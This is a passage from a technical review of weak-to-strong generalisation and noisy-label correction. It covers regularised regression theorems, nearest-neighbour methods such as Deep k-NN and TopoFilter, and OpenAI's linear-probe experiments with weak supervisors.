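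If the supervisor's penalty is at or above this value, the student never has a lower error than the supervisor, whatever penalty the student uses. If the supervisor's penalty is below this value, the student's own penalty can compensate and lower the error. When the student has more training inputs than features, any sufficiently small positive penalty does this. When it has fewer, it loses some information, so its penalty has to lie in a range that can start above zero, and in some settings no penalty works.

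One of the paper's simulations uses 500 features, 2,000 labels and $\sigma = 1$. With these values and true weights of squared length 1, a supervisor with no penalty has an average error of about 0.33, measured as the squared distance between its weights and the true ones. If the student has very many inputs, its weights are the supervisor's divided by $1+\lambda_s$, where $\lambda_s$ is the student's penalty. Setting $\lambda_s = 1/3$ shrinks the weights by a quarter and reduces the error to 0.25. A supervisor with the best penalty would have reached about 0.24 without a student.

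This gain doesn't help classification. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves the signs and order of the predictions unchanged, so accuracy and AUC stay the same. To classify better than its supervisor, the student has to shrink some directions more than others.

Moniri and Hassani's second theorem allows this. They give the student a weighted penalty that is much lighter along one direction, which is equivalent to making that direction salient, and they measure how well it matches the truth by a correlation $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the variable in the earlier example). The difference between the student's error and the supervisor's is then

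$$
\Delta-\zeta^2\Delta_\Gamma,\qquad \Delta_\Gamma\ge 0
$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference with an ordinary penalty. If $\zeta$ is large enough, the student can outperform even a supervisor with the best possible penalty. In simulations with such a supervisor, the student never won at low values of $\zeta$ and did win at high ones. Moniri and Hassani think of the favoured direction as something the strong model learned in pretraining. The gain therefore depends on pretraining having made the truth salient.

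### Better scaling and early stopping

When features differ in variance, a better penalty can change how fast the error falls as data accumulates. Wu, Chen and colleagues prove this in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) for models that pass the input through a layer of random, untrained units and fit only the output weights. They assume that the variance along each underlying direction and the true function's component in that direction both fall off as power laws.

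A special case makes the mechanism visible. Suppose the $k$-th direction has variance $k^{-2}$ and contributes $k^{-3}$ to the variance of the true function. A wide model that learns the first $K$ directions from $n$ noisy labels has an error of roughly

$$
\frac{K}{n}+\frac{1}{K^2}
$$

The first term is noise the model has fitted, and the second is the part of the truth it has missed. The error is smallest when $K \approx n^{1/3}$, where it is proportional to $n^{-2/3}$. A supervisor with too small a penalty might learn $n^{0.8}$ directions instead, and its error would fall only as $n^{-0.2}$. If the student's penalty limits it to the first $n^{1/3}$ directions, it discards the supervisor's noise in all the others, and its error falls as $n^{-2/3}$ again. A thousandfold increase in the supervisor's training data would reduce the supervisor's error by a factor of 4 and the student's by a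 factor of 100. The theorem also covers supervisors whose error does not fall at all.

Wu, Chen and colleagues contrast this with Ildiz and colleagues' earlier analysis of linear regression without a penalty, in which a student could have a lower error than if it had trained on true labels but could not improve the exponent. Even with a penalty, the exponent improves only if the student effectively learns fewer directions than the supervisor, and no student can have a better exponent than an optimally tuned supervisor. The student in these results is "strong" mainly because its penalty and width are well chosen. A developer who trains a small model on trusted labels can usually tune its penalty by cross-validation, so a student can then gain little this way.

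Wu, Chen and colleagues identify a second way for the student to outperform its supervisor, by recovering parts of the truth that the supervisor represents poorly. This works even if the supervisor was trained on noise-free labels, but it requires a student wider than the supervisor and a smooth enough target, and the effect disappears when both models are very wide.

Early stopping can replace the student's penalty. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. The student copies the supervisor's errors in full in the salient directions, which it learns first, but picks up only a small fraction of the errors in the other directions.

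Their main guarantee assumes that both models can represent the truth and that the truth lies entirely within the $k_0$ most salient directions. If the variances of both models' features fall off as $k^{-2}$, the supervisor trained on $N$ labels, and the student has learned $k$ directions, the student's error is at most of the order of

$$
\frac{k}{N}+\Big(\frac{k_0}{k}\Big)^{4}\frac{1}{\sqrt N}
$$

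up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the noise that the student copies in the learned directions, and it increases with $k$. The second is what remains of the supervisor's noise in the other directions. At the best stopping point, the shortfall of the PGR from 1 shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-0.4}$, so the student eventually recovers the whole gap. This theorem does not require the student to have better features than the supervisor, which also makes it an explanation of *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from the outputs of another with the same architecture. However, it applies to supervisors whose errors are mostly noise from their own training.

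### Errors that more data cannot remove

If the supervisor lacks a feature that matters, the student can be worse off permanently. Wu, Zhang and colleagues compare a student with unlimited weak labels from the best possible supervisor to one with unlimited trusted labels. The extra error of the student with weak labels is

$$
\frac12\big\lVert \Pi_S\,\Pi_T^{\perp}\,w_*\big\rVert^2
$$

Here $w_*$ describes the true function, $\Pi_T^{\perp}$ picks out the part that the supervisor's features cannot express, and $\Pi_S$ keeps whatever the strong model's features can express. Apart from a factor of one half, which comes from the definition of error, this is the formula of Xue and colleagues with the penalties removed. In both analyses, the student's error comes from exactly the part of the true function that the supervisor's features cannot express but the strong model's can. The student's remaining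 error of 0.16 in the example with $\zeta$ is of this kind, and more weak labels would not reduce it.

A biased supervisor is a harder problem. Suppose each weak label equals the true value plus a bias $b(x)$ that depends on the input. With unlimited data and no penalty, least squares gives the best linear approximation to this sum. The bias leaves the fit unchanged only if it is uncorrelated with every feature of the strong model. For example, if reviewers overrate long answers and the strong model represents length, as language models presumably do, the student learns to prefer long answers. As with the heuristic in the earlier example, more ratings would not help, and a penalty would help only if quality were more salient than length.

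Wu and Sahai cite a transfer-learning analysis by Somerstep and colleagues for the claim that naive fine-tuning on weak labels tends not to work, and they present their own theorem as a case where it works. Both conclusions can hold, because success depends on where the supervisor's errors lie in the strong model's features. Wu and Sahai's assumptions spread most of those errors over directions that are not salient.

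### Real activations and real weak labels

The formula of Xue and colleagues has the most direct support from real models. Computing it exactly requires the true labels, so Xue and colleagues used an upper bound that needs only the two models' features. It measures how strongly $P_s(I-P_w)$ can amplify any set of labels, and a lower value should mean a better student. They kept the strong model fixed, varied the supervisor and checked whether the measure predicted the student's error:

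| Strong model | Supervisors | What the student trained | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a model of molecules | 150 small transformers | Linear model on embeddings | Three molecular properties |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Linear classifier on embeddings | Two sets of moral judgements |
| Qwen-7B, a language model | 28 smaller language models | The whole model | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension |

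The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all three settings, including the last, where the features were not fixed. It also reflected differences that model size did not. Some supervisors with a hidden size of 64 produced better students than others with a hidden size of 128, probably because they had trained for longer.

These tests ranked supervisors for a given strong model. A high correlation does not show that any student outperformed its supervisor, and a developer cannot use it to predict how large the gain will be. The measure also has two adjustable settings, the cut-off for the principal features and the effective penalty. For the language models, Xue and colleagues had to choose which activations to treat as features, and embeddings from the last layer gave worse results than activations from all layers.

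The assumption that truth lies in a few salient directions holds only approximately. Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on only the most salient feature directions of each of five pretrained image models. The models that did better on the task needed fewer directions to retain 90% of their performance. This broadly supports the assumption, but their theorem requires the remaining directions to contribute nothing, and here they accounted for up to a tenth of the performance. In a separate test, a student built on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, learned to estimate people's ages from a weaker image model's predictions. The student's weights were concentrated in a small number of salient directions, as the theory assumes.

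Wu, Chen and colleagues' error formula closely matched the results of random-feature models trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but they tested improved scaling on simulated Gaussian data. Random features are also a poor stand-in for those of a pretrained network, because pretraining is supposed to make the strong model's features better than the supervisor's.

Fine-tuning can go beyond these results by changing the features themselves. Moniri and Hassani analyse a single step of gradient descent on the first layer of a small network. The student starts with a hard-to-learn feature from pretraining and learns an easy one from the supervisor without losing the hard one. They prove that the student's weights align with both features, but they do not prove that its error is lower than the supervisor's. They also warn that much more training on the supervisor's labels could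 make the student forget the hard feature.

The theorems apply much better to labels from a small model trained on trusted labels than to labels from a person. The small model's errors come from a limited training set or from missing features, which are the two cases the proofs cover. A person can also hold a consistent false belief about the task, which none of the proofs cover. Most of the theorems also concern squared error on numerical labels, and better numerical predictions need not mean better yes-or-no answers, as Moniri and Hassani's first case shows.

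## Cleaning noisy image labels with nearest neighbours

In 1972 Wilson proposed cleaning training data by discarding every example whose label was inconsistent with its three nearest neighbours, as Bahri and colleagues recount. This works only if nearby inputs usually belong to the same class. Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to class, because shifting a photograph slightly changes most of its pixel values. Later methods therefore measured distances between vectors inside a neural network. In the best-known methods of 2020, that network had usually been trained on the noisy labels. EleutherAI's probes instead use the activations of a model that was never trained on weak labels.

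### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose there are two classes, labellers flip 30% of the labels at random, and an input's 50 nearest neighbours all share its true class. On average, 15 of them have wrong labels. The majority is wrong only if at least 26 do, which has probability

$$
\sum_{j=26}^{50}\binom{50}{j}\,0.3^{\,j}\,0.7^{\,50-j}\approx 0.0009
$$

Ties add another 0.0014, so the vote fails well under 1% of the time. With three neighbours, the majority would be wrong 22% of the time, which is not much better than the labels themselves. If labellers flip 40% of the labels, a vote of 50 neighbours is wrong about 6% of the time, and a vote of 500 is wrong a few times in a million.

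With more than two classes, the most common label wins even if it has no majority. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, give the chance that a neighbour has label $j$:

$$
q_j=(1-\gamma)\,C(j)+\gamma\sum_k P(j\mid k)\,C(k)
$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of examples whose labels the noise replaces, $C(k)$ is the share of neighbours whose true class is $k$, and $P(j\mid k)$ is the chance that the replacement label for an example of class $k$ is $j$. With enough neighbours, the label with the largest $q_j$ wins the vote. Suppose there are ten classes, all the neighbours share the input's true class, and 60% of the labels are replaced by one drawn at random from all ten. The true label then has a share of 0.46 and each of the others 0.06, so the vote is almost always right even though most labels are wrong. If the replacement is always the same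 wrong class, that class has a share of 0.6 and the vote is usually wrong.

The formula assumes that the errors are spread evenly over each class. Drory and colleagues give the contrasting example of an annotator who labels every poodle a cat. If poodles lie close together, the vote corrects none of these errors, as with the long prompts in the earlier example. They also trained a network on MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong, and it reached about 100% accuracy when the errors were spread at random but about 80% when they were concentrated in a few groups of similar images. The network's output probabilities resembled the mix of labels among an input's neighbours, so ordinary training seems to have much the same strengths and weaknesses as a vote.

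Relabelling can even add errors. Suppose 60% of the labels are wrong in a region that contains a fifth of the data, and 5% are wrong elsewhere, for an overall error rate of 16%. A vote among many neighbours corrects everything outside the region but gives every input inside it the wrong label, so the error rate rises to 20%. Filtering out the examples whose labels disagree with the vote instead lowers the error rate among the remaining labels to 13.6%. But it removes every correct label in the bad region, so a model trained on the rest would get only wrong labels there.

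### Deep k-NN

Bahri and colleagues' method, Deep k-NN, applies Wilson's idea inside a network. It needs a noisy dataset and can also use a small set of trusted labels. It has four steps:

1. Train a preliminary network. If there are trusted labels, train one version on 70% of them and another on the same 70% plus the noisy data. The remaining 30% show which kind of training data works better.
2. Run the noisy examples through the chosen network and record their *logits*, the scores it gives each class before turning them into probabilities.
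3. Find each example's nearest neighbours by their logits, and drop the example if its label disagrees with their vote.
4. Train a new network of the same design on the examples that remain, together with any trusted ones.

The team tested this on six small tabular datasets and five image collections, with trusted labels for 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples. They corrupted between 0% and 100% of the other labels in three ways. "Uniform" noise replaces a label with one drawn at random from all classes, including the original. "Flip" noise always replaces it with a different label. "Hard flip" noise changes the label half the time, always to the same partner class, to imitate confusion between similar classes.

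The table shows some results for uniform noise with 5% trusted labels. Each number is the area under the curve of test error against noise rate, so lower is better. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the two CIFAR collections contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

| Dataset | No filtering | Trusted labels only | Deep k-NN | No filtering, neighbour vote as the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
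| MNIST | 2.75 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 2.72 |
| SVHN | 4.95 | 3.52 | 1.62 | 4.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.74 | 7.00 | 5.03 | 6.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.29 | 10.22 | 9.57 | 9.17 |

Deep k-NN was the best of the methods that retrained the network in 27 of the 33 combinations of dataset and trusted share. The last column suggests that much of this success came from the trusted labels, since a vote inside a network trained on all the data barely improved on the network's own answers. The range of noise rates also favours methods that make good use of trusted labels, because at 100% uniform noise the other labels carry no information. Still, with no trusted labels, Deep k-NN matched or beat its rivals on MNIST at every noise level.

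The method did less well on CIFAR-100, perhaps because neighbours are less informative in a space of 100 logits. It also did less well on hard flips in CIFAR-10 and SVHN. With hard flips, all the wrong votes go to one rival class, so the true label's lead is much smaller than under uniform noise.

Bahri and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, a label agrees with the vote exactly when it is the most probable label for that input. One condition is that $k$ is at most proportional to $S^D n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $D$ is the dimension of the space and $S$ is the smallest distance between any two corrupted examples. The theorem allows any pattern of corruption, but if two corrupted examples have nearly identical inputs, $S$ is close to zero and there may be no $k$ that satisfies this condition.

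### Relabelling in rounds

*KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2020) corrects suspicious labels instead of dropping them. Its algorithm, IterKNN, trains a network, gives every training image the majority label of its 100 nearest neighbours, and starts again with a freshly initialised network, because one that has already fitted the wrong labels tends to keep them. In each of the ten rounds, the loss is a weighted average of the losses on the corrected and original labels. The weight is all on the original labels at first and gradually shifts to the corrected ones. Without the original labels, the network would converge too quickly, because the majority vote also simplifies the labels of hard examples.

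A variant called SelKNN at first lets only the examples with the most credible labels vote. Networks usually learn correct labels faster than wrong ones, so SelKNN sums each example's loss over training and picks the 20% with the lowest totals in each class. This share grows by ten percentage points per round until every example votes.

On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, ordinary training reached 47% test accuracy, IterKNN 80% and SelKNN 86%. Two earlier methods that relabelled images using the network's own predictions reached 84%, so using neighbours accounted for only a small part of the improvement. At 20% noise, IterKNN's label recovery rate was 94.5%. If all 100 neighbours shared the image's true class, the vote would almost never fail, so most of the remaining errors probably come from neighbourhoods that contain more than one class.

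Kong and colleagues also found that the last convolutional layer gave better corrections than earlier layers, which hardly separated the classes, or the layer just before the logits, which they suspect the noisy labels had corrupted. On Clothing1M, a million photographs from shopping websites, about 38% of them mislabelled, SelKNN reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training.

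### TopoFilter

A nearest-neighbour vote uses one neighbourhood at a time. TopoFilter, which Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise*, also uses the connections among all the examples that share a label. It links each example to its nearest neighbours in the network's penultimate layer, then, for each label, removes the examples with other labels. If a labeller has mislabelled a dog as a cat by chance, its neighbours are mostly labelled as dogs, so it loses most or all of its links. TopoFilter then keeps only the largest connected group for each label.

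The edge of that group can still contain errors, so a second step removes any example that shares its label with less than a fraction $\zeta$ of its neighbours. The paper recommends starting with $\zeta$ at about 3/4 and lowering it towards 1/2 as the network improves. TopoFilter repeats the selection every five passes through the data and trains the network only on the examples it has kept. It selects from the whole dataset each time, so an example it dropped earlier can return.

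Both steps raised accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 60% uniform noise, accuracy was 73.7% with ordinary training, 78.7% with the largest groups alone and 80.5% with both steps. When 40% of the images in each class had the label of one other class, the accuracies were 84.9%, 85.4% and 87.9% respectively. On a subset of Clothing1M, TopoFilter raised accuracy from 68.9% to 74.1%. The CIFAR networks in all three 2020 studies were small by current standards, and their accuracies are now mainly of historical interest. EleutherAI later tried TopoFilter on language models, as discussed below.

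Keeping the largest group can catch some systematic errors that a vote would miss. If an annotator labels all poodles as cats, the examples labelled "cat" may form two groups, one of real cats and one of poodles. TopoFilter discards the poodles if they are the smaller group and no chain of neighbours joins them to the cats. But it would also discard a separate group of unusual cats with correct labels, and it would keep the poodles if they outnumbered the cats. Wu, Zheng and colleagues prove that their method keeps mostly correct labels and most of the clearly classifiable examples, but the proofs assume that the noise is independent of the input and that each class occupies a single connected region.

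### Memorised errors and frozen features

Neighbour votes fail if the preliminary network has poor features. In *kNet*, Mizrahi and Avidan (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 80% uniform noise. It reached 24% accuracy, and a vote among 101 neighbours in its penultimate layer reached only 22%. With a much stronger network that used ten trusted images per class, a vote among 51 neighbours raised accuracy from 84.9% to 86.2%.

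Good features can also deteriorate as the network memorises wrong labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image model, pretrained on the large photo collection ImageNet, on noisy CIFAR-10 labels. They flagged a label if most of the ten nearest training examples had a different label. The table compares the share of flagged labels with the true error rate after 2 and 40 passes through the data. The human labels come from CIFAR-10N, which has several sets of real annotations for the same images.

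| Labels | True error rate | Flagged after 2 passes | Flagged after 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, aggregate | 8.3% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| Human, random-1 | 16.5% | 17.6% | 3.1% |
| Human, worst | 39.4% | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| Symmetric noise | 20.3% | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| Symmetric noise | 58.4% | 84.9% | 25.0% |

After two passes, the vote estimates the error rate well unless the true rate is high. The 84.9% comes from the flagging rule. When 58% of labels are wrong at random, about 59% of correctly labelled images still have at least six neighbours with a different label, so the expected share of flagged labels is about 83%. Flagging a label only when another label is more common among the neighbours would avoid most of these false alarms.

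After 40 passes the model had fitted nearly all the wrong labels, and most of the vote's flags had disappeared. The number of labels it still flagged was 43% of the number actually wrong for symmetric noise, and between 11% and 23% for the human labels. The lower figures for human labels fit the view that human errors cluster among similar images, although Li and colleagues did not test that explanation. Memorisation also prevents accurate relabelling. In the fully trained models, the nearest other class in feature space was the true class for at most 8% of the wrong labels, which on CIFAR-10 is worse than guessing. On nine text classification set-ups, the vote separated wrong labels from correct ones with an average AUC of only 0.53.

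Freezing the features prevents the encoder from memorising the noisy labels. In *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021) proposed SimiFeat, which uses features from an encoder, such as CLIP, that was not trained on those labels. One version flags every example whose label differs from the majority vote of its neighbours. The other ranks the examples that share a label by how well the label matches the vote, then flags the worst matches, up to the number it estimates to be mislabelled. Zhu and colleagues report that SimiFeat beat most methods that train on the noisy labels, on both artificial and real-world noise. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) points out that the results are sensitive to the choice of encoder and distance measure.

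Two recent comparisons leave this approach out. Li and colleagues excluded SimiFeat because they were studying what an auditor can learn from the trained model alone. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, excluded methods that use outside models so that every method would have the same data. They found no single best method, but the most reliable one averaged the network's predictions over all of training, including the period before the network memorises the label errors.

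Frozen features do not solve the problem of an annotator labelling every poodle as a cat. SimiFeat's voting argument assumes that an example and its neighbours have the same true class and the same chances of each labelling error, and that the correct label is still the most common one among them. A better encoder makes it more likely that neighbours share a true class. It may also place the poodles closer together, but the most common label among them will still be "cat".

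## OpenAI's linear probes trained on weak labels

SimiFeat votes using frozen features from an image encoder. The same approach works with a frozen language model, and in December 2023 Burns and colleagues ran what seems to have been the first test of it on large language models. They trained linear probes on weak labels, using the activations of models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They wanted a substitute for fine-tuning that needed less compute, and they did not use the probes to relabel or filter data. Their results still put a rough limit on how accurate a probe's labels could be.

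### Probes in place of fine-tuning

In the main experiments, the team fine-tuned models of many sizes on 22 language datasets, each converted into a roughly balanced yes-or-no task, so guessing scores about 50%. The students almost always outperformed their supervisors. PGR was above 0.2 even when the supervisor was far smaller than the student, and it was often above 0.5 for the largest students.

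For the probing version, they froze both the weak and the strong model and trained a new linear classification layer on each, so the supervisor was a probe on a small model and the student was a probe on a larger one. They trained for up to 200 passes through the data with no weight decay (L2 penalty), and stopped each student when it agreed best with held-out weak labels. On a subset of the datasets, the results followed much the same pattern as fine-tuning, but with lower accuracy.

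The ceiling in this comparison is also a probe, trained on trusted labels, which makes the PGR higher than it would be against a fine-tuned model. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 0.62, the student probe 0.68 and the ceiling probe 0.72. The PGR is then 0.6. If fine-tuning the strong model on trusted labels would give 0.82, the same student has recovered only 0.3 of the gap between the weak supervisor and the fine-tuned model, which is the gap that matters to a developer.

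Early stopping was the only regularisation in this experiment. It favours salient directions, but choosing the stopping point by agreement with the weak labels also favours probes that imitate the weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues measured the effect of this rule only for fine-tuning. On the language tasks, stopping at the highest true accuracy instead gave a PGR about 0.1 higher.

They report no probes with a strong penalty. When they fine-tuned whole models, neither stronger weight decay nor dropout (another common form of regularisation) made a significant difference. They add that regularisation could matter more for a student that can fit the weak labels well. Fitting a probe first and then fine-tuning all the layers from there did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

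### Errors that a probe can copy

In a separate experiment, the team controlled how easily a student could imitate its supervisor. They took a medium-sized model's activations on SciQ, a dataset of science questions, and trained each supervisor on only the first $k$ entries of the activation vector. The supervisors learned from 10,000 trusted labels and labelled another 13,000 examples for a student probe that used the whole vector. The student could copy any supervisor exactly by giving the remaining entries a weight of zero.

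Students trained on the supervisors' own labels were barely more accurate than those labels. They agreed with the weak labels much more often than those labels were correct, so they had learned many of the errors. The team then made a second set of labels by randomly flipping trusted labels until they were only as accurate as the weak ones. Students trained on these were far more accurate than their labels. The team also added random flips to the labels of the supervisor with $k = 300$. The students recovered only about that supervisor's accuracy, so the probe had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

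The first result fits Wu and Sahai's expectation that a student copies its supervisor once weak labels greatly outnumber features, since the 13,000 labels probably outnumber the entries of the activation vector several times over. The penalty was also very light, as the team used the default setting of a standard software library, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.00004 for 13,000 examples. A stronger penalty might have helped if the truth was more salient in these activations than the supervisors' errors, but the experiment did not test this.

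The errors of real small models seem harder to copy. When the team fine-tuned students on these models' labels, larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. But when the team added a sentence to every prompt giving the supervisor's label as an opinion, the average PGR of fine-tuned students fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The supervisors were as accurate as before, but students could now copy the weak label from the prompt. Similarly, if a future model predicts human judgements well, a probe on its activations could easily learn to reproduce those judgements, including the wrong ones.

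### The limit set by linear readability

In the most informative probing result, Burns and colleagues compare five ways of training the strong model by average test accuracy on a subset of their language datasets. They plot all five averages but give numbers for only three, so the other two entries below are bounds that follow from their description.

| Training | Labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
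| Probe on the pretrained model | Weak | Below 72% |
| Probe on the pretrained model | Trusted | 72% |
| Fine-tuning | Weak | Clearly below 78% |
| Fine-tuning, then a new probe | Weak, then trusted | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | Trusted | 82% |

Label errors cannot explain the difference between 72% and 82%, because both figures come from trusted labels. Burns and colleagues conclude that the final activations do not represent the best solution to most of these tasks in a completely linear way. Part of a probe's shortfall therefore comes from the limits of reading the activations linearly, and no method of correcting weak labels can remove that part. Even if label errors had no effect on a probe, it would still be expected to average about 72%.

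This limits probe relabelling in particular. If the weak labels are 65% accurate, replacing them with the predictions of a 72% accurate probe would improve them, and the probe used directly as a classifier would have a PGR of 7/17, or about 0.41. If the weak labels are 75% accurate, replacing them with the same probe's predictions would make them worse.

Probe filtering can still work in the second case, because a filter only needs the probe's errors to differ from the supervisor's. Suppose the weak labels are 75% accurate, the probe is 72% accurate and their errors are independent. The two agree on 61% of the examples, and the label is correct on 89% of those. A developer who kept only those examples would lose 39% of the data but remove most of the errors. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a probe fitted to the weak labels will share many of their errors.

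The 72% figure may understate what these models represent linearly. The probes used only the final activations, and the same properties might have been easier to read from another layer. A better penalty might also have raised the score, since a probe with thousands of weights can overfit even correct labels. The figure is also an average over several tasks, which may range from almost fully linearly readable to hardly readable at all.

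### Fine-tuning first

Fine-tuning on weak labels and then fitting a probe on trusted labels gave 78% accuracy, closing 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. So training on partly wrong labels had made the correct answers easier to recover with a linear probe.

Some improvement is expected, because a fine-tuned model's output layer is itself a linear classifier on the final activations. Training therefore pushes the earlier layers to make the labels linearly separable in those activations. Since weak labels are correlated with the truth, activations that separate the weak labels will also partly separate the true ones. More surprisingly, the new probe clearly outperformed the output layer the model had learned from weak labels, although both used the final activations. The activations contained information about the truth that the model's own answers did not reflect. Burns and colleagues compare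 this to Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's finding that a model trained on biased labels can give very biased answers while its activations still represent the intended property well.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the weak labels. Fine-tuning also adapts a model to the format and subject of the task, and the comparison has no control for that, such as a model fine-tuned on the same texts without labels. Another of the team's experiments suggests that this adaptation can matter. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Before fine-tuning the strong model on weak labels, the team trained it to predict the text of the replies, ignoring the preferences. Ordinary weak-to-strong fine-tuning had recovered only about a tenth of the gap on this task, and the extra training raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2. The team did not measure whether the preferences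 had become more linearly readable.

The 78% also depends on trusted labels, which the developer is supposed to lack. It shows what the fine-tuned activations contain, but nobody could reach it from weak labels alone. A developer with plenty of trusted labels could fine-tune on them directly and get 82%. With only a few, it might be better to fit a probe after weak-to-strong fine-tuning, because a probe has far fewer weights to learn. Burns and colleagues did not report how the result changes with the number of trusted labels.

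They suggest a version without trusted labels, in which a developer would fine-tune on weak labels to make the property more linear and then apply a probing method designed for weak supervision. The second step is difficult because fine-tuning also makes the weak labels more linearly readable, and the output layer is already a linear fit to them. An ordinary probe trained on the same labels is therefore unlikely to find a different direction. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with neighbour votes, because most of the flags disappeared once the network had fitted its wrong labels. EleutherAI later ran several probe-based experiments on open models, with mostly negative results.

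### AlexNet as a supervisor for DINO

A language model may have read questions much like the test questions during pretraining, together with correct answers written by people. This could make the truth easier to recover than on a task that no one has solved. To rule out such help, Burns and colleagues repeated the test with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The strong models were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/8, a vision transformer, both pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels.

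AlexNet labelled the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, which has 1,000 classes. The team trained linear probes on the frozen DINO features of 40,000 images and tested them on the other 10,000.

| Strong model | AlexNet | Probe on AlexNet's labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

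Both probes outperformed AlexNet, although more than 40% of AlexNet's labels were presumably wrong and the errors depended on the image. The vision transformer had the lower PGR but the larger gain, 7.6 percentage points against 4.1, because its ceiling is much higher. Trained on AlexNet's labels, it was slightly more accurate than the ResNet trained on correct ones. A developer choosing between the two strong models by PGR alone would have picked the less accurate student.

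This is good evidence that a probe can correct a real model's errors using features that were learned without labels. The result may not carry over to yes-or-no tasks, because AlexNet's mistakes on one kind of image can be spread over several wrong classes when there are 1,000 to choose from, but with two classes every mistake on that kind of image gives the same wrong label. The experiment also has no fine-tuned DINO model for comparison, so it does not show how much using only linear probes reduced accuracy. The paper does not explain how the team chose the number of passes through the data, which was 20 for the ResNet probe and 5 for the transformer probe.

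### Readability during pretraining

If linear readability limits what a probe can recover, it may also predict how much a model gains from weak labels in general. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models with about seven billion parameters each. These students learned to judge which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless from 4,000 labels supplied by smaller models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B.

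Students built on the earliest checkpoints, including about the first 15 of Pythia, failed to outperform their supervisors. At later checkpoints, student accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. For each checkpoint, the team also trained linear probes on trusted labels, using the activations at the last token, and probe accuracy followed a similar pattern. The table shows how well the final-layer probe's accuracy and the model's ordinary evaluation loss each predicted student accuracy. The correlation for probe accuracy was calculated over the first 50 checkpoints. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit explains, and Spearman's coefficient compares only the rankings. Lower loss is better, so the Spearman coefficients for loss are negative.

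| Model and task | $R^2$, probe | $R^2$, loss | Spearman, probe | Spearman, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | −0.62 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | −0.49 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | −0.47 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is a substantially better predictor than evaluation loss. That holds for Pythia but not consistently for OLMo, where the loss did about as well on helpfulness by $R^2$ and better on harmlessness by rank correlation. The choice of checkpoints also favours high correlations. The first 50 checkpoints include models that had hardly begun to learn, and almost any two measures that improve early in pretraining will correlate. A developer would more likely want to compare fully trained models, and these correlations provide little evidence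 about that comparison.

The study is also unclear about whether its students were linear probes or fine-tuned models. The main text describes a linear layer on a frozen model, while the appendix describes fine-tuning. The learning rate of 0.00001 suggests fine-tuning, since it is a hundred times smaller than the rate Burns and colleagues used for their probes. If the models were frozen, the study compared a probe trained on trusted labels with one trained on weak labels, and a correlation between the two would be much less surprising.

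The paper's theory gives a reason to expect some connection. It treats pretraining as finding the most salient direction in unlabelled data. The student starts from that direction and then learns from weak labels by gradient descent. If the starting direction is close enough to the true direction $v_*$, the student's weight vector $w_T$ after $T$ steps satisfies, up to a small error,

$$
\mathbb{E}\lVert w_T-v_*\rVert^2 \;\le\; q^T D_0+(1-q^T)\,D_\infty
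$$

where $q$ is slightly below 1. $D_0$ is the squared distance at the edge of the region where the proof works. $D_\infty$ is a floor that rises with the step size and with the supervisor's bias. More training moves the bound from $D_0$ towards $D_\infty$. A student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing in this setting, even from correct labels.

The guarantee applies only when the starting direction is close to the truth. The maximum angle ranges from 0.6° to 6.1° across three example functions, although simulations suggest that about 50° can be close enough. In another simulation, the supervisor's direction had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth. Students that started with correlations of 0.7 or 0.9 ended up with lower errors than the supervisor, but one that started at 0.1 did not. The successful students were already closer to the truth than their supervisor before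 training on the weak labels, so much of their advantage came from pretraining. With very long training, their errors moved back towards the supervisor's.

The theory is about salience, but the checkpoint study measured linear readability. A probe trained on trusted labels can score well using a low-variance direction that pretraining never made prominent. Testing the theory on real models would require measuring how much of the activations' variance lies along the true direction, as well as whether a probe can find it.

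## EleutherAI's test of probe labels on 21 language datasets

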